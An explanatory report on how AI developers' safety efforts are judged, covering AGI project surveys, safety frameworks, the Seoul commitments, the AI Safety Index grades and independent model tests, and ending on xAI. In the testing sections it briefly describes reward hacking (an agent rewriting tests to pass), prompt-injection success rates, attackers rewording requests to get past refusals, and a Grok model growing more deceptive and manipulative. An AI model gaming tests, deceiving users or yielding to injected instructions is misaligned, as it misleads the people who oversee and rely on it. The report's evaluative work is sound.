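# Well-funded AI developers and state programmes judged to give little weight to safety

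## What it means for a well-funded AI effort to give safety little weight

Only a fairly small number of companies and governments can afford to build advanced artificial intelligence. Critics judge some of them to spend heavily on making AI systems more capable while giving little weight to preventing the harm those systems could do. These critics usually cannot see a developer's staff lists, budgets or internal tests, so their judgement depends a good deal on what the developer has chosen to publish, as well as on what they mean by "safety".

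A well-resourced actor is a company or state body that can pay for the computing power, staff and data needed to train models near the leading edge. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, including $135–145 billion by Meta, according to the technology writer Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, planned $88.1 billion for the year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. This money will mostly go to chips and buildings, and some of the hardware will serve cloud customers rather than train new models, so the totals are only a rough guide to who can compete, and they don't show how much any of these companies spends on safety.

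### Three meanings of "safety"

People use "safety" for at least three aims. Preventing catastrophe means keeping AI from helping someone build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, and keeping AI systems from escaping human control. Preventing everyday harm means protecting ordinary users and bystanders, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to hurt himself or a job applicant whom a model screens out because of her surname. Complying with content rules means limiting a model's output to what a government or the developer's own policy allows.

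Halden, an invented developer, sells a chatbot in a country with strict censorship. It employs two hundred people to keep banned topics out of the chatbot's answers, and officials who test the product find almost nothing to object to. Its record on everyday harm is mixed. The chatbot turns away most people who want help with a scam, but it will keep a lonely user talking until four in the morning. Nobody at Halden has ever checked whether the model could guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus, or written down what the company would do if it could. Halden's press office and a critic worried about pandemics could truthfully give opposite answers about whether anyone there works on safety, because they mean different things by the word.

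Real companies also differ in this way, though less starkly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies on severe risks. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyber attack. The one from Cohere, a Canadian developer, is about malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere may well be right that these are the harms its products are most likely to cause, but a reviewer looking for preparation against catastrophe will still mark the company down.

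### Effort, disclosure and behaviour

Suppose everyone agrees to talk about catastrophe. There are still three different things to look at, and critics often slide from one to another.

Safety effort is the people, computing time and power to delay a launch that a developer devotes to preventing harm. Safety disclosure is what the developer publishes about that effort. It is most useful when it gives results for a named model, because readers can't check a general assurance that the model was tested. Model behaviour is what the released system does when people use or attack it.

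The amount of safety work a developer does can differ from what its publications and its models' behaviour suggest. A secretive laboratory can run a strong biosecurity team and publish none of its results, perhaps because they would help an attacker. A company with only two safety researchers can publish an impressive report. A model may be harmless because its developer worked hard on safety, or because it is not capable enough to help anyone cause serious harm, and a careful developer can still release a model that behaves badly within a week.

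Outsiders judge developers mostly on what they disclose, because that is most of what outsiders can see. Even the expert grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Silence is therefore weak evidence that a developer is doing little safety work. It is still some evidence, because a developer that has paid for serious safety work and could publish it without danger has good commercial reasons to do so. Whatever the reason for the silence, it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

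### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first systematic attempt to judge AI projects from public material. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to find every active project aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains rather than perform a single task such as chess. It found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search and found 72 in 37 countries. Better searching explains most of the rise, since 24 of the 39 new entries had already been active in 2017.

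The number of projects mattered to them because they worried about a race. They cite a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the danger grows with the number of teams and with how strongly each team wants to win. The danger also grows as the teams become closer in ability, because skimping on precautions then gives a team a larger advantage.

For each project, the authors read papers, websites, news articles and code repositories, then put its engagement with safety into one of four categories. The 2017 column below includes projects that the first survey missed.

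| Category | What it meant | Active projects, 2017 | Active projects, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Dedicated efforts to address AGI safety | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the issues, has no dedicated efforts | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are incorrect or misguided | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Too little public information to judge | 39 | 38 |

The evidence for individual entries could be thin. AERA, a project at Reykjavik University, was rated active because its researchers had written about keeping an AGI safe while it improves itself. AGI Laboratory, a small American company, was also rated active, based on an ethics page on its website. AGi3 was rated moderate because its founder had mentioned "risks and dangers" in an interview five years earlier. AIBrain's chief scientist had worked on AI safety, but not for AIBrain, so the company was rated unspecified.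 Leabra, at the University of Colorado, moved from unspecified to moderate because of a 2017 paper that the first survey had overlooked.

A developer can be "dismissive" of safety without being careless. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a range of expert opinion at the time. Some researchers thought a seemingly minor error in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic, others thought training an AGI to have safe goals would take ordinary care, and others thought the danger was impossible or too remote to merit attention. A developer who sincerely holds the last view has little reason to spend money on safety, and calling that developer negligent assumes the view is wrong.

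Baum reported in 2017 that academic projects, which tended to speak of advancing knowledge, were less likely to be active on safety than corporate ones, which tended to speak of benefiting humanity. The 2020 survey repeated the point, but its counts support it only weakly. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, against 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more of the academic projects had been active or moderate, the order would have reversed. The difference by stated goals was somewhat larger, with 11 of the 20 purely humanitarian projects active or moderate on safety, against 4 of the 11 purely intellectual ones. In its summary of the 2020 survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also noted many small private companies with no visible safety work.

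The survey warns that this evidence could mislead in either direction. Some projects may have worked on safety privately, in which case the survey overstates the neglect. Others may have presented themselves as responsible while recklessly pursuing their own interests. One reason to take the second possibility seriously is that 45 of the projects were in for-profit companies, but only 3 named profit as a goal.

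The survey's main finding, that most projects were not active on safety, cannot safely be applied to today's large developers. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 53 were small or small-to-medium, meaning roughly fifteen full-time people or fewer. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. The survey left out work on deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) unless a project explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because there was too much of it to cover project by project. A search of Amazon and Alibaba found no AGI project at either company, and the survey found no large government project anywhere.

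Deep learning has since come to dominate the field. The paper had allowed for this, saying that its picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from such techniques. Amazon now has a written policy on catastrophic risks from its own advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute counts Alibaba's cloud division among the leading AI companies. Several of the largest developers also now publish long documents about how they handle danger, whereas in 2020 someone classifying a project might have had to rely on a YouTube interview.

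### Frameworks, tests and releases

The most important of these documents is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names the dangers it watches for, sets thresholds for them and states what it will do when a model reaches one. The first appeared in September 2023. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

In the version METR examined, OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Many frameworks also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing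 a model if adequate safeguards are missing. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting release in nine.

A threshold is useful only if somebody checks whether a model has crossed it. Dangerous-capability evaluations are used for this, and they test whether the model could help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The hard part is drawing out everything a model can do. A model that refuses during the test may still have the knowledge, and an attacker may later find wording that gets it out. By METR's reading, only seven of the twelve frameworks address this problem.

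Developers usually report such results in a system card (or model card), a document published with the model that describes how they tested it and what they found. Without testing by outsiders, the public has only the developer's account of its own product. Such external testing is more useful if it happens before release and the testers are free to publish.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add filters later or withdraw the model. It gives up most of that control if it releases open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, so its testing before release matters more. Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model without asking permission. The debate over openness predates today's models. Fitzgerald and colleagues contrast Nick Bostrom's argument that open-source AGI would intensify the race to build it first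 with Ben Goertzel's fear of leaving AGI to large corporations, which tend to concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their favour. A decision to release open weights is therefore weak evidence that a developer gives safety little weight.

Safety frameworks may not be worth very much yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that a reader could hardly predict what a company would do, or establish afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

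### The Seoul commitments

Frameworks became an expected practice in May 2024, when sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

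Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, explain how the signatory had chosen them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the signatory would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also promised to conduct internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

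The commitments are voluntary and leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, may withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information, and need only explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments "if at all". The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a company whose models trail the leaders can argue that nothing it builds is covered. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but months later three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report relayed in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

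When the Paris deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This strict test groups companies that published something incomplete with those that published nothing. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, separates the two. Twelve of the twenty signatories, including Meta and xAI, had published a framework by the end of 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. California's Senate Bill 53 now legally requires large developers to publish a framework.

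DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories. Mistral missed a deadline it had publicly accepted, while DeepSeek had never accepted one, but neither fact establishes how much safety work either company does internally.

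## How outsiders judge a developer's safety effort

Anyone who compares developers has to decide how much a missing safety framework counts against a company, and whether good research makes up for it. The AI Safety Index makes these decisions for its readers and gives each company a school-style grade. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI.

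### From nine companies to nine grades

The Summer 2026 edition came out in July. To choose companies, the institute looked at the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. It wanted companies that had deployed the most capable models, or had once done so and were still investing, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, from France, was included for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. Amazon and Microsoft, which have far more money than Mistral or DeepSeek, are not among the nine companies chosen.

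The institute's staff then gathered facts on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator is a practice or outcome on which companies visibly differ.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, external testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety tests, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
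| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very capable AI, monitoring of models in internal use, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policy, treatment of staff who speak up |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, stance on regulation |

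Staff drew on system cards, research papers, policies, test results and news reports, and stopped collecting on 3 June 2026. In April they also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai) answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for the previous edition.

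All this information goes into grading sheets with a column for each company. In the row on biological and chemical danger, the column for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test, including one in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model. The columns for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 contain only "Not Mentioned". These three companies all received an F for risk assessment. A reviewer could not tell from the sheet whether they had run no such tests or had run them without reporting them.

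Seven experts graded the companies. Five are professors who work on machine learning or AI safety (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng). Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains in their own fields, giving each company one letter per domain. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A. The factors within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could treat a lack of outside testing as decisive while another excused it because the internal work was strong.

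The institute converts the letter grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' points to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it contains. If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator in a domain, an existential-safety indicator would count for 1/24 of the total and an information-sharing indicator for 1/60.

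### The scores, and how the institute rounds them

The December column below comes from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, Winter 2025.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
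| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

A small difference in score can change a developer's letter grade. OpenAI had a C+ in December and has a C now, but its score fell by only 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded one of the domains, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one of them given it a B instead of a C.

xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh sounds dramatic, though in December only 0.15 points separated those two places. The change in its score is more telling, since xAI lost 0.52 points, or nearly half of what it had. Some of that may come from changes to the Index. The new edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both indicators sit in the current-harms domain, where xAI got an F.

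xAI's published letter grades don't match its published overall score. The company received a D- for risk assessment (0.7 points), a D for both safety frameworks and information sharing (1.0 each), and an F in the other three domains (0 points). The average over the six domains is 0.45, but the institute reports 0.65.

The gap arises because the institute calculates the overall score from the reviewers' average points, not from the letters it prints. If three reviewers give a company a D, a D- and an F for one domain, their average is 0.57. A D- starts at 0.7, so the printed letter is an F, but the 0.57 still counts towards the overall score. The difference between 0.45 and 0.65 for xAI amounts to 1.2 points across all its domains, which could come from an average of 0.3 in each F domain and an extra 0.1 in each of the others.

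All nine companies have a published score higher than the average of their letter grades, by between 0.06 points for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. Ordinary rounding would raise some companies' grades and lower others', so the institute is almost certainly rounding scores down to a letter grade. An F can therefore mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI and Mistral both received an F, but xAI's score is closer to Alibaba's, which was graded D-, than to Mistral's.

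The Index also contradicts itself in two places. Its text gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, while its table gives a C, which is what rounding down would produce. On existential safety, the text gives the industry's highest grade as a C-, but the highest in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither slip affects a score, but both are reasons to quote the number along with the letter.

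### The grader's own views

The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral party, because it wants binding rules and so has some reason to welcome bad grades. Its president, Max Tegmark, says companies' voluntary safety promises are not enough, as 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*. The institute leaves the grading to outsiders, but it chooses them, partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, and it also picks the indicators and prepares the evidence.

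Two of the indicators look especially questionable. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still be careful. If the indicators in the domain are weighted equally, scoring an A+ rather than an F on both would raise a company's overall score by about 0.14 points. That is enough to change a letter grade, but it is much smaller than OpenAI's 0.96-point lead over Meta.

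A company that ignores the survey can lose credit on other indicators as well as the survey indicator, because the answers also fill gaps in the evidence for those. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, supplied some details of their whistleblowing arrangements in their answers. This seems fair, since a company that wants credit for unpublished work can reply.

The reviewers may also share assumptions. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Russell says the companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely would probably have graded more generously, and might not have included existential safety at all.

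Removing existential safety hardly affects the ranking. Averaging the letter grades for the other five domains gives the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were only 0.01 apart, swap places. Existential safety lowers every company's score, but it does little to separate them because six of the nine got an F. The ranking is therefore better evidence than the absolute level of the grades, which depends heavily on how much preparation a reviewer thinks the danger requires.

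The panel didn't agree about everything. One reviewer complained that the industry's definition of dangerous capabilities was too narrow and "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)", which suggests that this reviewer's concerns weren't limited to hypothetical future systems. Reviewers also differed over companies with no known whistleblowing cases. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that no retaliation had come to light. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether a D was unanimous or the average of a B and several Fs.

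### Do the grades reward paperwork?

A bigger worry is that the Index measures how well a company documents its work. The institute largely concedes this, saying that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, can't independently verify companies' claims, and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The final grades are averaged expert opinions and "not results from an independent production audit", as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* puts it.

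Publishing a safety framework isn't enough to earn a good grade. xAI has published one but got an F overall, lower than the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got without publishing one. Reviewers also marked companies down when their conduct contradicted a policy. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

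The current-harms domain gives a rough idea of how the companies would rank if documents counted for less. It includes four sets of tests of the models, along with the companies' records on privacy, incidents and military work. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C- here, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind's C and well above Meta's D-. Overall, Google DeepMind scores more than twice as much as either Chinese company, and most of that lead comes from what it has published, organised and promised. These things might not matter much to someone choosing a chatbot, but they probably should matter to someone worried about what the next model could do, because good behaviour today is weak evidence that a company would notice a dangerous new ability.

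National differences further complicate the comparison. American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese law requires filings and security assessments before a public service launches. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises, and therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules alongside the evidence. But it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the severe risks of the most advanced models, so compliance with Chinese law doesn't by itself show that a company has tested for those risks.

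Mistral objects that the Index doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report carried by NDTV. The objection is partly fair, because Mistral releases open weights and one indicator measures how well a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, which has nothing to do with how a model is released. Tegmark says the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

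### Other ratings

Several other projects rate developers, but some of them share evidence with the Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It checks whether a framework identifies risks systematically, turns them into measurable thresholds, sets out safeguards and assigns responsibility. This is a good way to test whether a company's commitments are specific enough for a breach to be identified, but it doesn't show whether the company keeps them. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the Index's safety-frameworks domain, so poor ratings from both in that area are not fully independent.

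AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, looked more broadly at what companies do to prevent catastrophe. It was last updated in September 2025, before any of the models in the current Index's grading sheets came out. The Index still uses the site's list of published safety research and adds newer papers.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first two editions appeared in October 2023 and May 2024. The index measures how much companies disclose about their models, so it is more useful for finding secretive companies than careless ones.

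These ratings have little standardised data to draw on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. A single grade can also hide trade-offs, such as those in research the report describes, where gains in safety reduced accuracy.

### Staff, spending, research and complaints

It would be simpler to count the people and money that a company devotes to safety, but staff numbers depend on who counts as safety staff. The invented company Halden would look very responsible if the count included the two hundred people who keep banned topics out of its chatbot. At a real company, an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might belong to a safety team or a product team. Still, it is informative to know whether a company has any dedicated safety staff. Reviewers raised the framework grades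 of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

Spending would be a better measure if companies published comparable figures. The share of computing power that goes to safety might be the best measure, because safety work competes directly with training the next model for that power. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

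Published research is much easier to count. It shows that a company employs people who can do safety research and lets them publish it. But counting papers favours companies with an academic culture, and a paper about making models safe doesn't guarantee that anyone applied the method to a product. Several popular lines of research may also not be what is needed. One of the Index's reviewers argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

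Lawsuits can bring out internal documents that a company would never publish, but they take years, and a complaint gives only one side's account. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, which a court would still have to establish. A jury's finding, such as the $375 million one against Meta over children's safety, is stronger evidence. These cases mostly concern everyday harm, so they reveal almost nothing about a company's preparation for a catastrophe. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also attract more of them than a careless company with few customers.

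Former employees have seen things outsiders cannot, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. But they may have grievances or know only their own part of the company. Non-disparagement agreements keep some of them quiet. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company handles safety well, particularly if the company is small or its staff would face legal risks by speaking to journalists.

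### Tests of released models

Testing a model avoids many of these problems, but outsiders get little time for it before release. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that they used to have about five weeks with a new model and now sometimes have only five days (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). After release, anyone with an account can run tests, and two new projects compare many models this way.

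Gray Swan, an AI security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica, which relayed a TechCrunch report. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, an AI agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The models below are those the press reports gave figures for, and lower numbers are better.

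| Model | Developer | Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | Compromised by prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | – | 2.5% |
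| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | – | 94.3% |

The figures for the two Gemini 4 models count an attack as successful if any of up to 15 attempts succeeds. The result for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

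Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample. Gray Swan must have run each one several times, because a single failure in 25 attempts would already be 4%, but repeating a scenario doesn't make it more representative of what people ask models to do. Each scenario accounts for four percentage points, so three of them could explain the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between those two models and Anthropic's is far too large to explain this way.

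Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that listed 56 models. Its paper *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones on the same subject. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so the score combines the two rates, giving more weight to refusals. Four of the five evaluations behind the index are public. The company wrote the fifth to test whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get around their refusals.

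By design, the index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons or cyber attacks and the sexual abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also does not measure whether an agent cheats when nobody has asked for anything harmful, as Gray Swan's reward-hacking test does, so a model could do very well on one and badly on the other.

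Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters that block dangerous requests. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters. This is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can also leave the filters off. A low score for an open model may therefore reflect the decision to release the weights rather than careless training.

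Safety rankings depend on the tests used. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, ran the same tests on seven models, in up to 18 languages. On standard text benchmarks, it rated an average of 91.59% of GPT-5.2's responses safe, with Gemini 3 Pro second at 88.06%. Weeks earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had judged in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* that Gemini 3 Pro trailed other leading systems in safety. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that the safeguards of four leading models differed widely in strength.

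These disagreements can arise without anyone making a mistake, because two competent teams can easily build tests that favour different models. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations in 2025, it noted that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom".

### When grades and behaviour disagree

Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in the AI Safety Index, compared with 0.65 for xAI. Yet DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than xAI's Grok 4.7 on Gray Swan's test. This suggests that the Index's grades don't predict how reliably a company's models behave.

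The mismatch shows that a company can have a detailed framework and test extensively for dangerous abilities, yet still have a model that often cheats. None of the Index's indicators directly measures reward hacking, such as a coding agent gaming a test. The grades mostly cover things like whether a company checks if its model could help make a weapon. Reward hacking still matters, because a developer that can't get a model to do what people plainly meant has a problem that will become more serious as models work for longer without supervision.

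Gray Swan's test does not show that Google DeepMind makes as little effort as xAI. The Index covered Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, using evidence collected up to June, whereas Gray Swan tested newer models six months later. Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line, and the company's flagship model may behave differently. Google's newest models were the hardest to hijack by prompt injection, so a different choice of test could just as easily make the company look excellent.

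OpenAI and Anthropic did well on both the Index and the reward-hacking test, which is some weak evidence that both measures are sound. But a low rate of cheating on 25 scenarios does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Axios reported that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was among those behind a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The companies that run these tests also do business with the companies they test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use Gray Swan's platform, according to the company's $40 million funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards that name Gray Swan as a security evaluator. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks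 with advanced red teaming tools*. An OpenAI model had the best result on reward hacking, and two of Gray Swan's customers took the first seven places.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results give this some support, since an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection even though Gray Swan developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia. Customers may do well without any favouritism, because a company that pays Gray Swan to attack its models learns where they are weak. That would be real safety work, though it could also prepare a model unusually well for Gray Swan's own tests.

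Artificial Analysis has similar ties. It developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which build models, and its partners helped identify the harms the first version covers. Gray Swan is one of the supporters, so the two projects are not entirely independent checks on each other. The most convincing results would come from testers who have no customers among the developers and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

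## xAI, now part of SpaceX

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer rival, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI builds the Grok models and offers them through X, Musk's social network. By the end of 2026, it had received an F in the AI Safety Index, a former engineer was suing it for firing him, and two American states were suing it over sexual images.

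SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI became SpaceXAI in July, as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and then SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. The lawsuits and the company's own statements use several of these names for the same developer.

Lack of money is unlikely to limit xAI's safety work. In June its owner, SpaceX, was about to sell shares to the public in what Reuters called the largest offering ever, and it could afford a bigger safety team, whatever the size of the current one. SpaceX's planned capital spending for 2026 is a poor guide to how much computing power Grok's developers have, because it presumably pays for rockets and satellites as well as AI.

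### What xAI tests, and who can stop a release

xAI's safety framework sorts dangers into three groups. "Abuse potential" is about people using Grok to do harm, "concerning propensities" are tendencies such as deceiving or manipulating users, and "dual-use capabilities" are skills that help legitimate scientists and weapon makers alike.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found some of the framework's thresholds and threat descriptions useful, and gave it a D, one of xAI's two best grades. Their main complaint was that the framework names nobody with the authority to decide what happens after a model crosses a threshold, sets up no advisory, audit or oversight body, and has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. The institute therefore calls the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

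According to the reviewers, if a new version of Grok failed a biology test a few days before launch, xAI's staff could learn from the framework that the result was serious, but not who was responsible for cancelling the launch. The reviewers also complained that Google DeepMind lacks clear decision-making authority. OpenAI, unlike xAI, has a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can override it.

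The Index graded xAI on Grok 4.1, whose system card dates from November 2025. The institute's grading sheets describe the following tests.

| Danger | What xAI tested | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | General knowledge, fixing faulty laboratory protocols, understanding papers, genetic cloning, dual-use chemistry | Broadly similar to Grok 4 |
| Cyber attack | One set of knowledge questions and one set of hacking challenges | Similar to other leading models, well below human experts |
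| Deception and manipulation | Whether the model lies under pressure, and whether it flatters users | Both deception and manipulation increased |
| Speeding up AI research | Nothing mentioned | – |

xAI made a real effort on the biology tests. It also ran its dual-use tests on versions of the model without safeguards, which is good practice. But the card doesn't describe any tests by outside experts before release, and it doesn't assign Grok 4.1 a level of risk under xAI's own framework. The card shows that the model became more deceptive and manipulative, but it doesn't explain how large an increase would have delayed its release.

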